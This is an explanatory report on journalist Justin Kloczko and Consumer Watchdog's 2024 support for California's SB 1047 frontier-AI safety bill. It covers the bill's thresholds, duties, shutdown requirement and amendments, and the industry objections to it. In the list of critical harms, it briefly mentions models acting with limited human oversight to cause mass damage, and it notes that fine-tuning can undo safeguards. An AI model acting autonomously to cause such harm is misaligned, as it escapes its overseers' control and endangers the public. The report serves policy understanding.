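# Justin Kloczko and Consumer Watchdog's support for California's SB 1047

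## What was SB 1047, and what part did Justin Kloczko play in the debate?

Justin Kloczko is a former newspaper reporter who covers technology and privacy for Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit advocacy group in California. In 2024 he wrote in support of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to test them for catastrophic risks and guard against those risks. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

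Kloczko's record on SB 1047 is small, consisting mainly of four posts on Consumer Watchdog's website, all of which also cover other technology bills. Consumer Watchdog supported SB 1047 but did not sponsor it.

Before moving into advocacy, Kloczko reported on local government, education and criminal justice for newspapers in Connecticut. His Consumer Watchdog biography also mentions LA Press Club awards for stories in the Los Angeles Daily Journal about corruption in the city attorney's office and the city's water and power department. Prosecutors later brought criminal cases against several city officials. He came to AI legislation from journalism, not computer science. At Consumer Watchdog, his subjects include data collection, algorithms, energy, insurance and surveillance pricing (setting a customer's price from data about that customer). The organisation promotes state legislation, gives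 supporters sample letters to send to their representatives, and has campaigned for local ballot measures against political kickbacks.

### What the bill would have required

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, by running it over large amounts of data. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is a rough measure of the model's scale. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that went to Newsom, applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and the price of data did not count towards the $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only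 with inflation.

The tests and safeguards concerned "critical harms", which the bill defined as any of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
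- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a model repeated the contents of a public chemistry textbook and a reader misused them, the resulting harm would not have qualified. Most of the harms Kloczko usually writes about, such as the sale of personal data or algorithmic discrimination, would not have qualified either unless they reached the required scale.

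Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, build in the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have set out the tests for critical harm, the safeguards, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would have published a redacted copy, and the state Attorney General could have asked for the full one. The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to build a remote off switch into models that others had downloaded.

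Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation.

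From 1 January 2026, an outside auditor would have examined each developer's compliance every year, and a chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The bill would have let employees take their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner and barred the company from retaliating. This protection would have extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers working on these risks, and would have covered warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill.

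The Attorney General would have enforced all this through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages and injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve state regulations and guidance, and included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which depended on later funding.

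Some descriptions of SB 1047 fit an earlier draft better than the final version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division in state government to review developers' certifications and accredit auditors. Under that draft, audits would begin in 2028, the board would have five members, and developers would have to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm rather than take reasonable care. The committee wrote that no models of the kind the bill covered were yet known to exist. Kloczko first posted about the bill about two weeks after that hearing, when it still included the Division. Legislators removed the Division in August, in amendments that Kloczko followed closely.

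### Who would have been responsible: a worked example

If a lab had spent $150 million on computing to train a model and used more than 10^26 operations, the model would have passed both thresholds. The lab, as its developer, would have owed every duty described above. A first serious violation could have cost it up to $15 million in civil penalties, and a later one up to $45 million. If the same $150 million had bought only 9 × 10^25 operations, the bill would not have covered the model.

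A startup now spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy of the model, which means training it further on additional data. Fine-tuning produced a new covered model only if it both used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The startup is under the cost threshold, so it is not a developer under the bill and does not have to write a protocol or hire an auditor. The lab remains responsible for the original model, and its protocol must explain how it tests for the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning.

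The bill had a second category, the "covered model derivative", for copies and modified versions towards which the original developer had continuing duties. For fine-tuned copies, the definition in the final text also requires a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this means the startup's $2 million version is neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless the startup also combines it with other software, which the definition lists separately. This gap may have mattered little in practice, because the lab still had to take reasonable care that its original model did not materially enable a critical harm.

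A third company spends $12 million on fine-tuning. This passes the cost threshold, but the company becomes a developer only if it also passes the operations threshold. If the lab got just over 10^26 operations for its $150 million, then $12 million at the same price buys about 8 × 10^24, little more than a quarter of the 3 × 10^25 needed. In that case the third company is not a developer, and its version is a covered model derivative. The lab must take reasonable care that the derivative does not cause a critical harm, but it does not have to be able to shut down a copy it does not control.

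The answer changes if computing is cheap enough for $12 million to buy 3 × 10^25 operations, which means $150 million would buy 3.75 × 10^26. At that price or below, the third company has made a new covered model and becomes a developer itself, with its own protocol, tests, audits and incident reports, while the lab keeps its duties for the original model. A company that spent less than $10 million was therefore not a developer, and one that spent more became a developer only if it also used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

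### From introduction to veto

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a log of the bill's official actions, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
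| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Senate votes against SB 1047 rose from one in May to nine in August, but few senators changed sides. The roll calls in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that two of the nine had voted for the bill in May, six had not voted, and one had voted against it both times. In the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost.

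### Kloczko's part

In California politics, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and works with the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their reasons for backing it differed. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, stressed public safety. Economic Security California Action was also worried that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, according to analyses reproduced by CalMatters. The sponsors' arguments are not evidence of what Kloczko thought, even where he reached the same conclusion.

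Kloczko gives his own views in the four posts, which are dated approximately from the events they describe. Consumer Watchdog's *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature* appeared first, around 3 July, just after the Assembly Judiciary Committee's vote. It covers seven bills, on subjects from browser privacy settings to driverless trucks, and has a separate section on SB 1047, where Kloczko makes most of his case. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* followed around 16 August, the day after the Appropriations vote. In it, he explains the amendments and repeats much of the July argument, some of it word for word.

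Both posts say that SB 1047 had cleared a Senate committee, but it had cleared an Assembly committee. The mistake probably arose because most of the other bills in these round-ups had started in the Assembly and were before Senate committees at the time. The error doesn't affect the argument, but the posts are quick legislative news with an advocate's commentary and are unreliable on procedure.

After the bill passed, Kloczko's posts focused on Governor Newsom. Consumer Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?*, from early September, describes the companies and politicians who were urging a veto. The last post, *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, appeared around 30 September, the day after the veto, and covers SB 1047 as one of five technology bills Newsom had vetoed.

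Consumer Watchdog also wrote a letter in support of SB 1047. The July and August posts both link to it, but neither quotes it nor names the person who signed it, so they give no basis for attributing any of it to Kloczko. The organisation is not among the registered supporters in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, which came before any of his posts. More surprisingly, it is also missing from the August and October Senate floor analyses, which list 43 supporters, including AI safety groups, startups and a district council of ironworkers. These lists are not perfectly reliable, since the same two analyses put the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce under both support and opposition.

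There is little record of Kloczko's part in the debate beyond the posts. He appears to have published no op-ed on the bill in an outside newspaper, and his remarks to the press were about a related veto. While the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, he went on the San Francisco television station KTVU and talked about how companies can use people's online data to discriminate against them. Consumer Watchdog posted the appearance on 4 September as *Several Tech Bills Head To Governor's Desk* (Kloczko, 2024). The summary of the appearance does not mention SB 1047.

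## Why did Kloczko support the bill, and how did he answer the industry's objections?

Kloczko supported SB 1047 because he thought lawmakers had left social media unregulated for too long and should not make the same mistake with AI. In his July post for Consumer Watchdog, he asked readers to imagine that companies like Facebook had been required 20 years earlier to show that their products were safe. He wrote that no law required this, and that disrupted elections and widespread damage to mental health followed. He described SB 1047 as an attempt "to stop a repeat of the past".

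Wiener made the same argument in a statement printed in the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis, citing "hard lessons learned over the last decade" from letting new technology grow unchecked. But the comparison fits SB 1047 only loosely. Disrupted elections and poor mental health would not normally have counted as critical harms under the bill. Facebook in 2004 was also a small company with a cheap product, so a law with a $100 million threshold would not have covered it. An equivalent law for social media would probably have applied to Facebook only once it was large, and would then have required tests for the wrong dangers. Kloczko's more general point, that it is better to check a product for serious harm before millions of people depend on it, still holds.

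In the July post, Kloczko warned that AI could make possible crimes and weapons of mass destruction that people cannot yet imagine. But he did not explain how a model might help someone build such a weapon, or how likely that was. He argued, as a consumer advocate would, that companies should prove their products safe and have a public body to oversee them, "much like other industries have". After the veto he described the bill as "simply making companies test for safety".

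In August he also wrote that the bill was meant to prevent "Terminator 2 from coming true". He was probably joking, but the line was awkward for the bill's supporters because a few days earlier Wiener had complained, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that opponents kept dismissing them as "doomers" with Terminator fantasies. Wiener said the bill addressed nearer dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid.

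### "Calling their bluff"

Second, Kloczko argued that AI companies had already promised to do most of what SB 1047 required but "don't actually want to be held to it".

Major AI labs had indeed made voluntary testing and safety commitments to the White House and at international meetings, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) also cited the White House commitments in its *Floor Alert* urging legislators to vote no. It pointed out that many of its members had signed them, and argued that this was a reason to leave the matter to national policy. The Assembly committee agreed with Kloczko on the substance, finding that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers "already claim to implement".

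This evidence doesn't fully support the word "bluff". A company can mean to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide whether it has kept it, especially when the promise is vague and the penalty is a share of what the model cost to train. Kloczko gave no example of a lab breaking its word, though The Markup had something close to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in violation of internal safety rules. The alleged release came before the White House commitments, so it didn't break them, but it shows why someone might not trust a company to police itself.

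Wiener made a version of the argument that does not assume bad faith. He said in hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in a year or five years, or what profit pressures they would face. Unlike a law, a sincere promise from today's managers does not bind their successors.

### The objections

By July the dispute had become bitter. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". Kloczko listed three objections from the tech world: innovation would go to China, startups would suffer, and developers would go to jail. He did not name a company or quote a letter. He replied mostly with short denials, saying that the bill would not stop companies from making money or innovating, that it would not limit computing power, and that no developer would go to jail. In August he repeated these denials, added one about open-source models, and called the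 objections "scare tactics by tech billionaires".

Most of his replies match points in Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), an open letter answering the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The letter is dated 1 July, a day or two before Kloczko's post. Kloczko credited Wiener with only one of the points, the one about existing liability law.

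### Would innovation leave for China, or for Texas?

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would "deter AI innovation". CalChamber warned that it would give other countries a chance to dominate AI. a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener, argued that Chinese companies were quickly catching up with the best American models and that this was the worst time for new burdens. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

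Kloczko had no specific answer on China and instead pointed to California's history. In July, he wrote that the state had led the world in technology for over 50 years while also leading in regulating it, and that regulation had not stopped "the Googles, Apples and Open AIs of the world". In August, he cited Facebook, Twitter and Google as examples.

This is fair evidence against the idea that any new rule will drive companies out of California. Wiener had a better example in the state's 2018 privacy law, which opponents had said would make everyone leave. But neither example proves what SB 1047 would have done. Google and Apple succeeded, so their history doesn't show how many other companies moved away or never started. a16z noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023, but those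 figures don't isolate the effect of regulation either.

If, as Kloczko argues in his opening, Facebook did so much damage because no law made it show that its product was safe, then its growth is not evidence that companies thrive under such a law.

SB 1047 would also have imposed a new kind of duty. As a16z pointed out, technology regulation usually begins when a company offers a product to consumers, but the bill would have applied before training started. A privacy law changes how a company handles data but lets it keep selling its product, whereas SB 1047 could have kept a finished model off the market. Kloczko named no earlier California law that had done this to a software company.

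Wiener argued that developers could not escape the bill by moving, because it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. a16z answered that the bill contained no such condition and concluded that a developer could escape by moving. The final text's definitions of "developer" and "person" do not mention any link to the state, but a16z's conclusion does not clearly follow, since a company that moved to Austin and kept selling to Californians would still have had to deal with California's Attorney General. US Representative Zoe Lofgren raised a harder problem in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats. Companies might "simply not release models in California", she wrote, as Meta had recently done with some of its systems in Europe. Neither Kloczko's history nor Wiener's point about headquarters rules that out, though giving up the California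 market would have cost a company a great deal.

### Would startups suffer?

More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator arguing that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Kloczko replied that many companies would not be affected, because the bill covered only models that cost $100 million or more to train and had "the computational power of a Chat GPT".

He was right about the money but wrong that the bill would cover ChatGPT, and this error weakened his case. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. Kloczko wrote in the same post that the bill concerned systems "that haven't been invented yet".

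a16z disputed that the thresholds protected startups, with mixed success:

- It argued that even early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and cited startups that had raised more than that from investors. But raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing for one model, which is what the bill counted.
- It listed three existing models that probably exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, and the one for new models was more than three times as high.
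- It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The June text already limited the main duties to "developers", a term that left out people who made small changes.
- It was right that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost when it wrote, on 2 August. Legislators added the $10 million minimum later that month.

The indirect effects are harder to dismiss. Engine, a nonprofit that speaks for startups, explained them in a letter to Wiener on 6 August. Many startups skip the most expensive part of the work, training a large model, and instead adapt an open one, whose weights anyone can download. If the bill made large companies less willing to release open models, these startups would lose out even though it placed no duties on them. Competition between model makers also keeps prices down for startups that pay for access. Engine also objected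 to a requirement to certify safety before training, which the June amendments had already dropped, but its main argument did not depend on that objection. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, had made the related argument that the March draft would protect the largest developers from new rivals.

Kloczko's reply covered only who would have to comply. He did not address Engine's objection that startups might lose access to models that other companies built, though nobody had measured how large that effect would be.

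### Could developers go to jail?

Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. In an introduction to a podcast interview, a16z claimed more narrowly that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could mean jail for perjury.

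Kloczko's reply in July was flat: "developers will not be going to jail. That's never even happened before."

When he wrote this, the bill did contain a criminal penalty. The June text required a senior officer to sign the company's annual certification under penalty of perjury. The certification had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safeguards would fail. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, as Wiener stressed, so an honest mistake about a model's behaviour would not have qualified. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false as written, but a16z's narrower claim was correct.

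A more careful objection was that the officer had to sign a forecast under penalty of perjury. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a critic named Lengerich accepted that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but doubted that it could work for predictions of what a general-purpose technology might do. a16z added that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. Wiener's answer about honest mistakes deals with guilt, so it does not address companies listing risks defensively.

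Kloczko's weakest reply was that sending developers to jail had "never even happened before." According to a16z, no government had ever required software developers to certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury before release. If so, no one could have been jailed under such a requirement. By the time of his August post, legislators had agreed to remove the perjury clause, so his denial about jail was by then accurate. He also dropped the claim about precedent from that post.

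After the denial, he added a point he credited to Wiener, that people could already sue AI developers under tort law (the law of compensation for harm) and safer systems might spare companies some of those suits. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the bill could also have created a new legal risk for companies. a16z noted that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses, and that SB 1047 added large penalties and possible orders to shut down or delete a model.

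### Would the state shut down open-source models?

Y Combinator argued that the shutdown requirement and the safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Kloczko did not address this in July, but in August he wrote that open-source models "will not be subjected to an emergency shutdown".

The text supports him on downloaded copies, because the developer's shutdown duty covered only models it controlled. But the June text also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines on which a customer trained or ran a covered model. Someone running a very large open model on rented machines could therefore have lost access in an emergency.

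Opponents had a stronger argument about liability. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back or control what people do with them. CalChamber gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had never used. It compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around it. The comparison exaggerates, because the final bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and covered only harms that the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled.

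Still, the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, had a similar worry. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for its model until someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. "It is not clear that this is possible", the committee wrote. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. The first number is about 65 million times the second. A little retraining might therefore undo safeguards that a lab had spent months on, and the lab would have had to plan for this before releasing the weights.

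Meta argued that fear of being held responsible would make developers less likely to publish their models. Kloczko's reply about emergency shutdowns does not address this argument.

### Did the bill cap computing power?

Kloczko's most clearly correct reply was that the bill did not ban large AI models. The committee stated that the bill "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". The threshold determined which models needed testing, and a company could train a model of any size.

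The closest thing to a cap in the opposition letters was an objection to an earlier draft of the bill. That draft let developers exempt a model by certifying, before training it, that it would lack dangerous capabilities. CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" because nobody can test a model that does not exist, and Chamber of Progress thought the real aim was to stop development altogether. The June amendments removed both the exemption and the certification two weeks before Kloczko's first post.

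The same amendments strengthened a different limit, which Kloczko never mentions in his posts. Under the earlier draft, developers were to "refrain from" releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee thought this might only require developers to try not to release such a model, so it changed the wording to a clear prohibition. The committee's later analysis of SB 53 lists the ban among SB 1047's main provisions.

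Under the bill, a lab could have spent $150 million training a model, found a danger it could not fix, and been unable to sell it, despite Kloczko's claim that the bill "won't stop companies from making money". The committee expected this only in extreme cases. A consumer advocate could easily defend this rule, the bill's strictest, by comparing it to the ban on selling cars with faulty brakes, but Kloczko never had to because he presented the bill as a matter of testing and paperwork.

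### Should the law have targeted uses instead?

Many opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Chamber of Progress complained that it addressed model developers "instead of addressing problematic users, or even problematic applications". Y Combinator wanted people who abuse AI tools to bear responsibility, and Engine preferred rules for harmful outputs and high-risk applications. a16z added that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

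Kloczko did not answer this objection at length. His Facebook comparison implies that a company should be responsible for what it puts on the market, but he never applied the comparison to a general-purpose model that other people adapt.

Wiener gave the fullest answer in his letter to Lofgren, where he argued that some dangers come from what a model can do, whatever its developer intends it for. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon and said that "today we cannot defend against those things". If that is right, punishing the user comes too late, and it is the developer who can test the model before anyone can misuse it. Wiener also denied that legislators had to choose between regulating models and regulating their uses. He listed nine other bills on particular uses of AI, including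 deepfakes and automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. Two of the nine, on election deepfakes and discriminatory algorithms, appear alongside SB 1047 in Kloczko's July round-up.

Wiener's answer is most convincing for biological weapons and major cyberattacks, where a single misuse could be catastrophic and developers know roughly what to test for. It is weaker for the bill's last category, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, because developers cannot easily test for a danger that nobody has specified.

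## What did he make of the amendments and the lobbying?

Kloczko thought the August amendments had weakened SB 1047 but kept its main requirement. He attributed the changes to lobbying by technology companies, particularly Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In September he warned that many of the companies opposing the bill had influence with Governor Newsom.

### What changed in August

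Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August, the day the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The fullest summary is Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the earlier bill with the California Legislature's final text.

| Subject | Before the amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
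| Developer's duty | Reasonable assurance against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Annual statement | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance with no perjury clause |
| Civil penalties for unsafe practices | Possible even if a violation harmed no one | Only if a violation causes harm or poses an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Available, with shutdown and deletion of a model named as remedies | Still available before any harm, but without naming those remedies |
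| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division and a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | No developer duties below $10 million |

Under the old wording, a developer had to be reasonably sure that its model would not enable a critical harm. The journalist Lovely notes in *Lies and deception* that the text expressly did not require full certainty. Under the new wording, the developer had to take the precautions a reasonable person would have taken. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety and security protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A developer could not have defended itself simply by showing that it had followed a weak protocol.

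Kloczko's August post for Consumer Watchdog described four changes, three of them correctly: the new standard of care, the removal of the perjury clause and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. He did not mention the removal of the Frontier Model Division until September. In August he wrote that the bill would create a body to oversee AI development, which was still true because the Board of Frontier Models remained in the bill.

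### Could the state still act before a disaster?

Kloczko's fourth point was wrong. He wrote that the Attorney General could previously sue for negligence before a catastrophe, but "now it can only sue for injunctive relief after an event". The final text let the Attorney General seek penalties, damages and court orders after an event. It also allowed court orders before one. Anthropic (2024), which had wanted less enforcement before harm, complained to Newsom on 21 August that this power was "still a vector for overreach".

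Suppose a lab spent $150 million on computing to train a covered model and released it without running the required tests. Under the bill's text before August, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty at once. Under the final text, the lab would have faced no penalty for skipping the tests if nobody had been hurt and no threat was imminent. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to make the lab run the tests or withdraw the model. According to Calvin, California law would have required the state to show that the violation threatened irreparable injury for such an order. If the release posed an imminent threat to public safety, a first penalty could have reached $15 million even if nobody had been hurt.

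Kloczko relied on a TechCrunch article for his summary. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, which also draws on TechCrunch, says the Attorney General could sue a company after a catastrophe and could separately ask it to stop an operation he finds dangerous. Kloczko seems to have treated these two powers as one. He also wrote before the amended text was out, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates to 19 August.

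Kloczko was not the only writer to misstate the penalties. Ten days later, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) gave $50,000 and $100,000 as the penalties for AI developers, when in the final text they applied to auditors and operators of computing clusters. Kloczko did not correct his mistake in September, but his reference to "reduced civil penalties" implies he knew some penalties remained.

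### A little less teeth, or a lapdog?

In August, Kloczko wrote that several technology bills had come out of committee with "a little less teeth". Citing TechCrunch, he said SB 1047's framework was "still intact". In September he made the same judgement himself, writing that "the thrust of the bill remains intact" because companies building very large, expensive models would still have to test them for safety.

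Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, judged the same amendments much more harshly. In *California SB 1047*, they wrote that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They had admired the original bill for creating a new state agency and letting the Attorney General sue negligent companies. They compared the amended version to a law that held an offshore drilling company to account only after an oil spill. They hoped legislators would build on the bill if it passed, but feared that legislators would consider the problem solved.

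Their oil-spill comparison makes the same mistake as Kloczko's summary. Under the final text, the state could have gone to court to stop the drilling. The claim that "requirements became suggestions" is also wrong, since the protocol, the tests, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models all stayed mandatory. Their objection to losing the agency is stronger, because the Attorney General can act only on violations that somebody notices, and the amendments removed the office that would have specialised in noticing them.

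Kloczko's conclusion, "a little less teeth," is more accurate than the summary of the Attorney General's powers he based it on. If that summary had been right, his phrase would have been too mild, and the Coalition's verdict would have been closer to the truth.

Business groups also thought the core of the bill had survived. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organisations asked Newsom to veto it, saying the amendments had affected only "certain issues at the edges of the bill", such as perjury. They had an obvious reason to play down the concessions, but the final text supports their description of the amendments.

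Kloczko had his own reservation, writing that the bill largely preserved a system in which businesses "self-report" their safety practices. That describes most of the bill fairly, since companies would have written their own protocols and run their own tests. But it leaves out the annual outside audit, which the amendments made stricter by providing for binding rules for auditors and penalties for any who knowingly misreported. Kloczko gave self-reporting as one reason critics on the left considered Wiener "too cozy to tech business interests", but he did not say whether he agreed.

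### Did Anthropic still oppose the bill?

In the September post for Consumer Watchdog, Kloczko argued that the amendments had failed to win over the bill's opponents. He wrote that those who "still don't like the bill" included the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, the developers OpenAI, Meta and Google, "and yes, Anthropic".

In Anthropic's case, this was at best misleading. In July the company had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. In its August letter, sent about two weeks before Kloczko's post, it called the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this.

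Anthropic said the bill would probably be a manageable burden for companies like itself. It particularly liked the requirement to adopt a safety protocol and be honest with the public about it. It pointed out that nothing at the time prevented companies from making misleading statements about their protocols or test results. This supports Kloczko's complaint about voluntary promises better than anything he cited himself, and it came from a company that had made such promises.

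In its letter, Anthropic objected to the court orders, the short deadline for reporting incidents, the identity checks on cloud customers and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse. It also worried that the rules for auditors were ambiguous. "Don't like" could loosely describe a company with this many reservations, but Kloczko listed Anthropic among companies that wanted the bill defeated. OpenAI had written to oppose the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to say it was probably worth having.

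Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* counted Anthropic among the bill's cautious supporters. Fortune (2024) reported more precisely that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Either description undercuts Kloczko's claim that the concessions had achieved nothing. The concessions had moved one major developer from conditional support to hesitantly favouring the bill, even though, as Wiener acknowledged, legislators had not accepted everything the company asked for.

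### Who had Newsom's ear?

In his September post, Kloczko writes mostly about the people trying to stop SB 1047. He introduces the bill as "a tough call", probably meaning for the governor, and does not directly ask Newsom to sign it. He is more direct about two other bills, calling one on browser privacy "a no-brainer to sign" and saying one on driverless-car data "should be signed".

Citing Fast Company, Kloczko wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had hired the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors to work against SB 1047. Jason Kinney, an associate of Governor Newsom, leads the firm. Newsom violated his own Covid-19 guidelines by attending Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant. Kloczko also included Axiom's statement that, after the dinner, Kinney had put up a firewall between his work for Newsom and the firm's clients.

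Two opinion pieces hostile to Andreessen Horowitz also report the hiring. Lovely says the firm engaged one of Newsom's closest advisers, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names Kinney himself as the lobbyist. Even if Andreessen Horowitz did hire Kinney, that does not show that he discussed the bill with Newsom or that Newsom changed his mind as a result. The firewall would make such a conversation less likely, but only the lobbying firm said that it existed.

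Newsom may not have needed persuading. Kloczko quoted his warning that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI. The business groups quoted the same remark in their veto request, and said Newsom had made it at a symposium at the University of California, Berkeley, earlier that year. In September he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce, "I want to maintain our dominance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He was on stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, who is godfather to his oldest child. Newsom had friends in the industry before the lobbying began, which supports Kloczko's point about access but makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one lobbying contract.

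Kloczko also named Y Combinator, noting that it had given early funding to companies including Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash. Y Combinator had opposed the bill openly, organising the startup founders' public letter. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz backed a similar campaign in New York that year, so their opposition to this kind of law did not depend on a connection to Newsom. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had campaigned against SB 1047, later told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias". A financial interest is a good reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false.

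### The Democrats in Congress

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill. Kloczko named three of them, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, and, citing The American Prospect, wrote that nearly half of their "top 20 career donation totals" came from tech and software companies. In an October Guardian op-ed, reposted by the ethics blogger Currier, Lovely wrote that Google was the biggest donor to the three, giving nearly $1 million in total.

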